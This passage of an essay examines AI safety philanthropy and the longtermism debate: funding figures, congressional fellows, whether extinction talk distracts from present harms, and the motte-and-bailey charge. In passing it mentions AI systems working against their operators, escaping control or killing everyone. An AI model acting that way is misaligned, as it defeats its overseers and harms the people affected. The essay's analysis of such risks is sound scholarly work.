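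The early grants did not strictly require longtermism, however. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, estimated at least a 10% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within twenty years. If there was also a one-in-ten chance that such AI would kill everyone, the expected death toll would be about 60 million people then alive. If bednets save a life for every $5,000 spent, the OpenAI grant would have done as much good as bednets by removing one ten-thousandth of that risk. It would have done an equal amount of harm if it increased the risk by the same fraction by helping a company that went on to speed up the race.

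A funder who cared only about people alive today could have made the same grants with the same estimates of the risk, but hardly any such funder had those estimates in 2017. I think concern for the far future mattered most at this stage, because it had drawn to the subject the small group whose estimates later worried other people.

### A new name and six times the money

Open Philanthropy later renamed this part of its work from "Longtermism" to "Global Catastrophic Risks". Its *Glossary of Terms* explains that these risks "could threaten the lives of many people in the near future". Staff now often ask how much a grant reduces the chance of an event that endangers billions of people.

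Some longtermists disliked the change. *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, guessed that worries about public relations explained nearly all of it. Rethink Priorities' studies, described in *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, did find that the public consistently liked "longtermism" less than the alternatives and liked reducing global catastrophic risk fairly well. Zabel replied that she had drafted her argument in the summer of 2022, before the movement's worst publicity, and that what had influenced her since was the shrinking time before advanced AI.

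The new name matters less than whether the grants changed. A funder who wants to protect billions of living people would seriously consider work on nuclear war. The glossary lists AI, biosecurity, forecasting and training people to work on these risks, but no nuclear program. Leaving out nuclear war makes more sense if risks are ranked by their threat to humanity's long-term potential than by deaths. Open Philanthropy may also have thought that money could achieve less against nuclear war, but the field was not crowded with funders, since the MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest funders of nuclear risk work, was leaving it.

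The recent growth in spending is harder to attribute to cosmic stakes. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, says the funder committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. The value of a cosmic-scale future did not change over those years, so it cannot explain a sixfold rise. The head of the program gives two reasons for the increase: transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and Coefficient wants organizations to be ready for the many new donors it expects.

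Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, spent most of his career there on global health and wellbeing. In the organization's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he writes that he was at first skeptical that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He changed his mind because AI kept progressing faster than he expected.

But an expected increase in wealth also explains some of the growth, because spending on poor people's health has jumped as well. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised that year's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls this a one-off surge and says Coefficient made it mainly because it expects more money from Good Ventures and others. GiveWell's recommendations are getting about as much as AI safety, which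 would not happen if cosmic stakes determined the whole budget.

### Who lost money

Berger writes that Coefficient still has to make some "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". The $351 million for AI safety in 2025 was not far below the $418 million that GiveWell committed from all its donors that year, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). At $5,500 a life, the AI safety money could have saved about 64,000 people from malaria, if malaria programs could have used it all at that cost.

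Crary was concerned about other causes missing out on support, namely movements against racism, environmental destruction and other injustice. She also criticized effective altruism's older charities for not challenging unjust institutions. Without longtermism, Open Philanthropy would probably have spent more on bednets and on freeing hens, because its near-termist budgets favored human health and farm animals. I see little sign that it would have paid for research on biased algorithms or for the movements Crary supports.

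Other foundations fund work on AI's present effects. In October 2025 ten of them, including MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar, announced Humanity AI, which plans to spend $500 million over five years on areas such as jobs, education and democracy. That averages $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025.

### Other funders, companies and governments

The FTX Future Fund was the most openly longtermist of the large funders. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, set it up in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. By the end of June it had recommended about $132 million in funding across all its causes. FTX went bankrupt in November. Crary reports that the fund's commitments included $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, $15 million to Longview Philanthropy and about $7 million for fellowships,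 prizes and the like. As critics say, this money helped build the movement itself.

Yet even the Future Fund treated the size of the danger as an open question. In September 2022 it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who could greatly change its estimates, which included a 15% chance that humanity would lose its future to uncontrolled AI if general AI arrived by 2070. A lower estimate might have led the fund to move money from AI to pandemics or some other threat to the long-term future, but would have been less likely to lead it to fund malaria work.

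The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also includes humanity's long-term survival in its mission. It recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, most of it for work on AI.

Career advice followed a similar path. The advice group 80,000 Hours had long used longtermist arguments to rank AI near the top of its list of priorities. In April 2025 it said it would focus on helping the transition to general AI go well, because such systems might arrive by 2030. Someone who cares only about people alive today could accept that reason, but the group's readers and staff had been hearing the longtermist arguments for years.

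| Funder | Amount | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Prevent catastrophes that endanger billions |
| FTX Future Fund, all causes | About $132 million by June 2022 | Improve humanity's long-term prospects |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $34 million in 2025 | Long-term survival and flourishing |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | Make AI serve people and communities |
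| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year in 2025 | Understand the risks of advanced AI |
| US AI Safety Institute | Up to $10 million in 2024 | Testing and standards |

In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety, about four times the British institute's annual budget in 2025. When one private funder spends much more than governments, its values can shape the field, which makes the critics' claim more plausible here than it would be in medicine or climate science.

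AI companies rarely publish what they spend on safety. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligence, but Fortune reported the following May that the team doing this research never received it. Investors put $25.2 billion into generative AI in 2023, about 150 times what Open Philanthropy committed to AI safety in 2024. Most of the money in AI is therefore invested for profit, and longtermists have had far more influence over safety research than over AI itself.

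### Fellows in Congress

Critics also point to government staff funded by longtermist donors. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying more than a dozen fellows to work on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon had started with money from Open Philanthropy. Politico's sources worried that the fellows would push lawmakers to focus on remote catastrophes and to adopt licensing rules that suited the leading AI companies, which included Anthropic, a company Moskovitz had invested in.

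Horizon replied that the program had no particular policy goals and took people with a range of views about AI risk. Open Philanthropy said it left the placements to Horizon. These replies answer the charge that a funder dictates laws, but they don't fully answer the worry about attention. A senator's office with a free expert on dangerous AI will probably hear more about dangerous AI, whatever the expert's views.

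Funders with no interest in the far future also pay for congressional fellows. Two months later, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Showing that Horizon's fellows changed priorities would require comparing the bills and hearings of offices that hosted them with those of similar offices that did not. I don't know of a study that has done this.

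### A funder who counts only the living

If Moskovitz and Tuna had cared only about people already alive, but had otherwise shared their advisers' beliefs about AI, they would probably have started later, or at least more slowly, and funded some different work.

| Work | Appeal if only living people count |
|---|---|
| Testing models, preventing misuse, securing AI systems | High, because it also prevents smaller disasters |
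| Keeping control of AI that may be disobedient | High if such systems are close |
| Long-term research on aligning superintelligence | High if it is close, low if it is 50 years away |
| Refuges, space governance, the values of distant societies | Low |
| Getting medical benefits from AI sooner | Higher than for a longtermist |

Coefficient's largest grants of 2026 mostly fall in the upper rows. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment. Its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI that may be working against its operators, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. To save as many expected lives among people now alive as the same money spent on bednets, the Resolution grant would have to cut the risk of extinction by about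 1 in 275,000. The head of Coefficient's AI program thinks transformative AI may be only a few years away. Someone who shares that view and counts only people now alive could approve all three grants.

The reasons Coefficient now publishes would also suit such a funder. Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025) says that markets neglect catastrophic risk because safety benefits everyone, that competition tempts companies to spend too little on safety, and that governments have been slow to respond. These are reasons to expect too little safety work, and economists give similar reasons to expect too little pollution control.

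Contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum disagree about whether a funder concerned only with the present would give to AI safety at all. In *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift*, the author guessed that such a funder would do better to help people and animals directly, but had not done the calculations. A commenter from the Effective Institutions Project replied that, by the organization's rough estimates, preventing catastrophes was the better choice even over ten years. Another commenter thought that anyone who expected AI to make living people immortal might do better to speed up AI or to fund very cheap cryonics, which freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them later.

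If powerful AI is only a few years away, a longtermist funder and one concerned only with people alive today would pay for much the same safety research in 2026. They would disagree more about refuges, space and how long to delay AI.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

A funder can choose not to fund work on present harms without making anyone else ignore them. The distraction argument is that talk of extinction does make people ignore present harms, or at least gives politicians and companies an excuse to.

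Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that if the signers thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, company heads should shut down their data centers at once, but that if the signers thought the danger was further off, everyone should give more weight to harms already happening, such as growing inequality and the loss of freedom to governments and corporations. Lazar and colleagues thought most signers held the second view. They also thought runaway AI would need a scientific advance nobody could foresee.

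That reading was reasonable in 2023 but fits 2026 less well, since some people who fear extinction now expect the danger within years, and others do want the data centers to stop. The dilemma also omits Russell's point that a distant danger may still need work today.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument step by step. Talk of existential risk supposedly has four effects:

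1. It increases hype and investment.
2. It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It helps companies turn public discussion towards the future.
4. It leads politicians to write laws for future AI.

Some critics argue that talk of extinction drives investment in AI and gives executives more power, and so distracts people from the harm that AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues found little support for any step of this argument. They thought that ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for the surge in investment, and that executives are powerful in most industries whatever people say about extinction. On distraction, they noted that California's governor had signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They accepted that some trade-offs are real. For example, a regulator worried about bias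 might make companies clean their training data, which would do little against an AI that escaped control.

One co-author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Some of their evidence is also out of date, because California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI. A bigger problem is that they often show only that attention to present harms did not fall. A critic can answer that it would have risen faster if nobody had talked about extinction, and examples of bills that passed cannot rule this out.

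In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tried to isolate the effect with three online experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms, such as bias, or described its benefits, and then said how much various risks from AI worried them. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction.

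*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, concluded that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich news release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

The experiments tested only part of the claim. A participant can worry about both bias and extinction, but a foundation that spends $160 million on alignment cannot spend that money on something else, and a committee that holds a hearing on rogue AI has less time for other hearings. The participants also saw a few headlines rather than years of news and lobbying, and most of them do not write laws or make grants. A closer test would give legislative staff a fixed number of hearings to schedule, show half of the staff warnings about extinction, and compare how many hearings each group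 gave to fraud or discrimination.

Talk of extinction may be a weak way to move the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in advocacy and communications, argue that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced lasting mobilization, and that people become more concerned when they hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction is unlikely to distract voters from those subjects, but it could still draw foundation money away from them, because only a few people decide how a foundation spends its budget.

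Extinction clearly did not dominate the US Senate's closed forums on AI in 2023. One of the nine was about alignment and doomsday scenarios, and the others dealt with matters such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. Counting forums is a crude way to measure legislators' priorities, because a single forum can affect legislation more than the other eight combined.

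## The charge that present-people arguments hide a cosmic agenda

Some critics say that talk of extinction also misleads the public about what the speakers want. On this account, advocates warn that AI could kill everyone, but their real aim is a vast future for humanity's successors, in which ordinary human beings may have no place. Philosophers call a doctrine defended this way a motte-and-bailey.

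### Shackel's castle

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, took the name "motte and bailey" from a type of medieval castle. The bailey was good land inside a ditch, where people wanted to live but could not hold out against a serious attack. The motte was a stone tower on a mound, dark and damp but very hard to capture. The defenders withdrew to it under pressure and returned to the bailey once the attackers gave up. Shackel thought people defend some doctrines the same way. They make an exciting claim, fall back on a dull one when someone objects, and return to the exciting claim later.

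One of Shackel's examples is Michel Foucault, who wrote that truth is "already power". Foucault also defined truth as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Shackel replaced the word "truth" in Foucault's text with this definition, which left ordinary remarks about how institutions work. Foucault could therefore say striking things about truth and, if challenged, reply that he had only meant the procedures.

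A person can retreat from a bold claim by swapping it for a weaker one, or by keeping the same word and changing its meaning. Critics have accused AI safety advocates of both. Shackel was describing people who rely on the bold claim when nobody objects and retreat from it when somebody does, so believing both a bold claim and a modest one isn't enough to fit his description.

### The charge under other names

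The best-known critics make this charge without using Shackel's term. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* accuses the leaders of effective altruism of using causes such as poverty to attract donors and recruits to a movement that had always been devoted to AI risk. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, argues that from the start the movement presented global poverty to the public and new recruits, while committed members discussed AI and other existential risks. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* accuses Silicon Valley billionaires of deliberately confusing public discussion of extinction.

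Techdirt and Gleiberman portray effective altruists as using the respectable cause of fighting poverty to hide an AI safety agenda. That is different from the charge that people use the danger to the living to hide a goal of settling the galaxy. Even if effective altruists once played down their interest in AI, it doesn't follow that they are hiding something when they now say that AI might kill people alive today.

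Another version of the charge concerns the definition of longtermism. According to Salon's *Selling longtermism* (2022), advocates chose the mild definition, on which the long-run future is one important priority among others, essentially for marketing reasons. In a comment on *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, MacAskill said he promotes the mild version because he is more confident that it is true, and because he thinks it achieves nearly as much, since strong longtermism usually recommends the same actions. Critics can fairly cite the second reason as support, but MacAskill gave both publicly. Democracy Journal's *The Long Long Long Run*, a review of his book *What We Owe the Future*, questions whether philosophers should be salespeople at all.

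Torres thinks the mild definition misleads people about what they are agreeing to. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres imagines that Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, set to kill a million people in a thousand years, and that Suzy invents something that will prevent a million people from being born in a thousand years. Anyone who thinks future people matter will object to Joey's bomb. But on the impersonal view, Suzy's invention is just as bad if the lives lost would have been equally good. Torres argues that most people who hear that "future people have moral worth" will think only of cases like Joey's, while the arithmetic of cosmic stakes depends on cases like Suzy's.

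As the example shows, a person can agree that we shouldn't leave nuclear waste for our descendants without agreeing that we should bring 10^45 digital people into existence. But the warning that AI may kill people doesn't depend on that second claim, because it concerns people who are already alive.

### Three kinds of extinction

Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of “human extinction”*, wrote in Salon that the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 "conceals a secret" about what some of its signers mean by extinction. Torres distinguished three kinds:

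- Terminal extinction happens if Homo sapiens dies out forever.
- Final extinction happens if Homo sapiens dies out and leaves no successors.
- Normative extinction happens if humanity has successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

The table applies these definitions to four cases.

| What happens | Terminal | Final | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone | Yes | Yes | No |
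| An unconscious AI kills everyone and makes paperclips | Yes | No | Yes |
| Engineered posthumans flourish while the last ordinary humans die out | Yes | No | No |
| An AI kills everyone, and its conscious successors flourish | Yes | No | No |

Most people would call all four cases human extinction. Torres argues that people with a certain worldview care only about the first two, because they want a universe full of valuable lives and don't mind whether those lives are human. Someone who expects 10^52 digital lives could see the third case as progress, even though Homo sapiens disappears. The same person could think the worst thing about the second case is the loss of worthwhile successors rather than the deaths of 8 billion people.

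Torres supports this with quotations. Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that preserving humanity forever as it is now might "squander our legacy". Bostrom wrote that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Derek Shiller went further in a 2017 paper, giving a speculative argument for engineering our own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives could use the planet's resources.

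These passages show that some writers would welcome successors, but Torres goes too far in concluding that they "aren't too worried" about whether Homo sapiens exists. Someone who thinks a flood that kills a thousand people is far worse than one that kills ten still wants to prevent the smaller flood. Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute, made a similar point about Bostrom. He had called a disaster that humanity survives "a small misstep for mankind", but in the next sentence he suggested that perhaps we should see the collapse of civilization and an existential catastrophe as equally unimaginable evils. Torres replied that this remark has almost no effect on Bostrom's arguments. That is a fair criticism of how Bostrom ranks dangers, but it does not show that he is indifferent to billions of deaths.

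We can test Torres's claim as Shackel tested Foucault's, by replacing "extinction" in the 2023 statement with "the loss of all worthwhile successors". The danger that most safety researchers describe resembles the second case in the table, and it counts as extinction on either reading. A signer who privately meant the loss of all worthwhile successors would therefore not mislead anyone about wanting to prevent that danger.

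The two meanings differ in the third and fourth cases. An interviewer could ask a signer whether it would be a catastrophe if AI killed everyone and its successors then flourished. If the signer says no, the public has misunderstood what the signer means by extinction and should not trust the signer to decide which AI systems may replace us.

### What the TESCREAL label explains

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru call the worldview behind this hope TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL bundle*, they traced the goal of building artificial general intelligence to these movements, and the movements to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argued that companies use the language of safety and benefit to humanity to avoid accountability. They also argued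 that engineers cannot properly test a system meant to do everything, because they need a defined task to test it against. They urged researchers to build systems for specific tasks instead.

The argument about testing holds whatever the companies' motives are. It is an argument for safety on behalf of people alive today and does not depend on the far future. Its remedy resembles the narrow tools that some signers of the 2025 superintelligence statement wanted.

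In *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally*, a November 2025 Jacobin interview reprinted by ZNetwork, Torres said that the worldview is everywhere in Silicon Valley and includes a "pro-extinctionist stance". The interviewer, Doug Henwood, brought up Elon Musk, who has called humans a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence, and the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated when a journalist asked whether he wanted the human race to endure. Torres took both as expressions of the worldview, but added that Thiel wants to live forever in his own body, while many others in Silicon Valley expect digital beings to take over.

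Most of these examples come from people who build AI or invest in it, so they are weak evidence about the people who call for safeguards. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly worries that "AI paranoia" would delay a digital utopia. Someone who hopes for digital successors may therefore oppose AI safety rather than use it as a cover.

Brennan makes a related criticism in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, arguing that people who share some assumptions can still want different policies, and that accepting one of the seven TESCREAL ideologies does not mean accepting the rest. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen share assumptions such as the idea that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread across the stars. But Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delay would lead to the deaths of sick and starving people whom AI could help. Brennan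 compares this to a medieval peasant noticing that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections, which does not mean they want the same laws. Brennan also says that many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

Brennan also argues that the real disagreement is about facts. People who think AI may kill everyone within 30 years worry about AI, people who don't may worry more about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". But two people who agree that the risk from AI is 0.1% may still disagree about whether to give the next dollar to AI safety or to malaria nets, because only one of them counts future generations. Brennan's point is more convincing when both people think the risk is high and near-term.

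The conduct Torres criticizes includes fundraising, advice on how to talk to journalists and attempts to avoid putting people off. Brennan replies, correctly, that all social movements do these things. But ordinary outreach can still mislead, so we need to look at what the advocates advised one another to say.

### Why advocates recommend talking about death

Scott Alexander's April 2022 advice to tell people that AI "might kill you and everyone you know" seems at first to support the critics. He knew the pattern well by then, having helped popularize Shackel's term, as he recalls in Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014).

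One of Alexander's reasons was tactical. Talking about death avoids the accusation that advocates lack empathy for people who are suffering now. Another was that talking about death directs objections to the most important question, whether we are likely to die soon. An audience arguing about our duties to people in the year 30,000 isn't checking the evidence about AI. Neel Nanda had recently given similar advice in a post, *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*. A commenter on Alexander's post wanted people who reject longtermism to feel welcome in AI safety, and thought their willingness to work on it should not depend on contested moral philosophy.

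On this account, advocates leave out the far future because people can make a good decision about AI safety without considering it, just as a patient can make a good decision about a vaccine without hearing the doctor's theory of justice.

MacAskill disagreed with Alexander, which counts against the idea of a coordinated plan to hide longtermism. He wanted advocates to promote both ideas and see which caught on, though he leaned towards longtermism. As an example of how promoting a means instead of the goal can go wrong, he said that people told to eat less meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which doesn't help chickens.

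He also thought longtermism might be no harder to sell. He cited message tests by Rethink Priorities in which "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did noticeably better than "existential risk" as names for the danger. A commenter answered that two of the three most popular messages were mainly about risk, and that the results therefore favored Alexander. The commenter also could not find the study on Rethink's website. Rethink's later published tests support the commenter on one point, since the public liked the word "longtermism" less than the alternatives.

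The same research gives some evidence that advocates did not choose their message only for its popularity. When Rethink asked which of about ten risks the government should prepare for, AI came last. MacAskill did not think this result meant much, but advocates who only wanted a popular cause to hide a cosmic agenda would have done better to talk about pandemics.

Some contributors thought Alexander's approach was not open enough. One argued that it was most honest to be upfront about both the philosophy and the evidence. Another disliked MacAskill's talk of promoting "memes", which sounded to them like tricking people into a belief.

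The philosopher Jeff Sebo (2024) asks whether effective altruism is "esoteric", which in ethics usually describes a view whose followers have reason not to spread it openly. He hypothesizes that it partly is, because people who want to do the most good have to pursue nearer aims chosen to serve that ultimate aim. Pursuing a nearer aim is not dishonest. A longtermist who spends every day testing AI systems for dangerous behavior may rarely think about cosmic-scale futures, and can still tell anyone who asks why they chose the job.

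### Two good reasons or one hidden one

Suppose a baker asks the town council for a pedestrian crossing outside her shop because drivers have hit three children there. She also expects the crossing to bring in customers, but doesn't say so. The injuries are reason enough to build the crossing, so her silence does not lead the council into a bad decision. Now suppose she cites the same injuries to get the council to move the bus station to a site next to her shop. A crossing would protect the children just as well and cost far less, so the injuries do not justify the move, and she probably wants it for the customers.

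To show that an AI safety advocate is doing what the baker does in the second case, a critic would have to establish four things:

1. The same person or organization holds both the modest claim and the bold one.
2. They keep the bold claim from the people they are trying to persuade.
3. The modest claim, on their own estimates, does not justify the policy they want.
4. They act on the bold claim when the two recommend different things.

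Critics often show only that a movement holds a cosmic worldview, not that the particular person making the argument does. *Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation*, a forum post, suggests that a group may seem to retreat from a bold claim when its members have been making different claims all along. Torres concedes that not everyone who signed the 2023 statement accepts the worldview, but says that many notable signers do, and that at least 90% of the funding for the organization behind the statement comes from people who share it. This shows the worldview's influence, but signers do not necessarily share the beliefs of the organization's donors.

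Withholding is also harder to show because Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill have published their hopes for the far future in books and papers, and Gleiberman herself describes the agenda as "hidden in plain sight". But a legislator who hears five minutes of testimony will not have read any of this, so what matters is whether the witness answers honestly when asked about it.

Even when the modest reason is enough, being open about other motives matters if the audience has to rely on the speaker's judgment. If the baker supports her case with her own count of near misses, the council should know that she also expects more customers. The same applies to an AI safety advocate whose case depends on a personal estimate of the risk.

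As for conduct, Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) objects that some of the people who warn of extinction are among the AI industry's biggest champions. Torres says they need AI to create their utopia but fear building it carelessly. However, people who care only about the living may also want to build AI soon, for the sake of medicine. Another forum post, *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes a shift in attention from extinction to dangers such as extreme concentration of power. That shift could also reflect concern for the living, because a dictator with powerful AI would threaten them too. Spending on things that do little for the living is better evidence of a cosmic agenda. The field's largest funder did plan early on to aim at least half its money at the long term, but it published those plans, so it was not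 hiding them.

### Testing, a ban and a refuge

Suppose an advocate privately hopes for 10^52 digital lives, but asks Congress for $1 billion to test AI systems and talks only about the danger to Americans. At $10 million a life, the tests are worth the money if they save 100 Americans in expectation, which means lowering the probability of extinction by 1 in 3.3 million. If the advocate thinks the risk is 1% and the tests would remove a thousandth of it, they would save 3,300 Americans in expectation, 33 times as many as necessary. If Congress accepts these estimates, it would be right to fund the tests even if it learned about the hope for digital lives, because the advocate has two reasons that are each sufficient and the danger to Americans is one of them.

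A ban on superintelligence until 2050 is harder to defend this way. Suppose the advocate puts the risk of launching today at 10%, and the ban would remove all of it. If people now alive have 40 years left on average, then with a launch today they would each lose an average of four ordinary years (10% of 40), plus a tenth of any extra years AI would give them. With the ban, they would lose about a fifth of those extra years, because about a fifth of these people will have died by 2050. So the ban is better for them only if AI would extend their lives by less than 40 years. For a ban until 2100, when only 15% of them would still be alive, the limit is about five years.

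An advocate who expects AI to cure aging, puts the risk at 10% and still wants the ban must have another reason, but it need not be a cosmic one. They may think companies have no right to gamble with other people's lives, or want their grandchildren to inherit a human world. Torres rejects the cosmic vision entirely but, according to Brennan, also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

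A permanent ban would be a strange goal for someone who wanted a posthuman future. A commenter on Alexander's post observed that a total utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible whoever enjoys it, would prefer a 1% chance of a glorious transhuman future and a 99% chance of extinction to a guarantee of five billion years on Earth. Such a person might support a ban that was sure to end, but would have reason to oppose one that might last forever. The OpenAI employee who hoped for a galaxy shared with many superintelligences also promised to fight any permanent pause.

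Refuges are the clearest case in which the danger to living people is not enough to justify the expense. A network with room for 10,000 people could hold one person in 800,000, and on the earlier assumptions it would cost $165 million per expected life saved. A commenter on Alexander's post likewise said that bunkers and plans for rebuilding civilization make little sense if the only aim is to protect people now alive.

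But an argument can depend on the far future without hiding it. Shulman and Thornley, for example, openly defend refuges as a benefit to future people. Someone applying to a longtermist foundation for a refuge grant has good reason to be just as open, since the foundation wants to fund benefits to future people. The charge would fit a politician who wanted refuges so that humanity could one day settle the galaxy, but asked taxpayers for $16.5 billion on the grounds that the refuges would keep their families safe.
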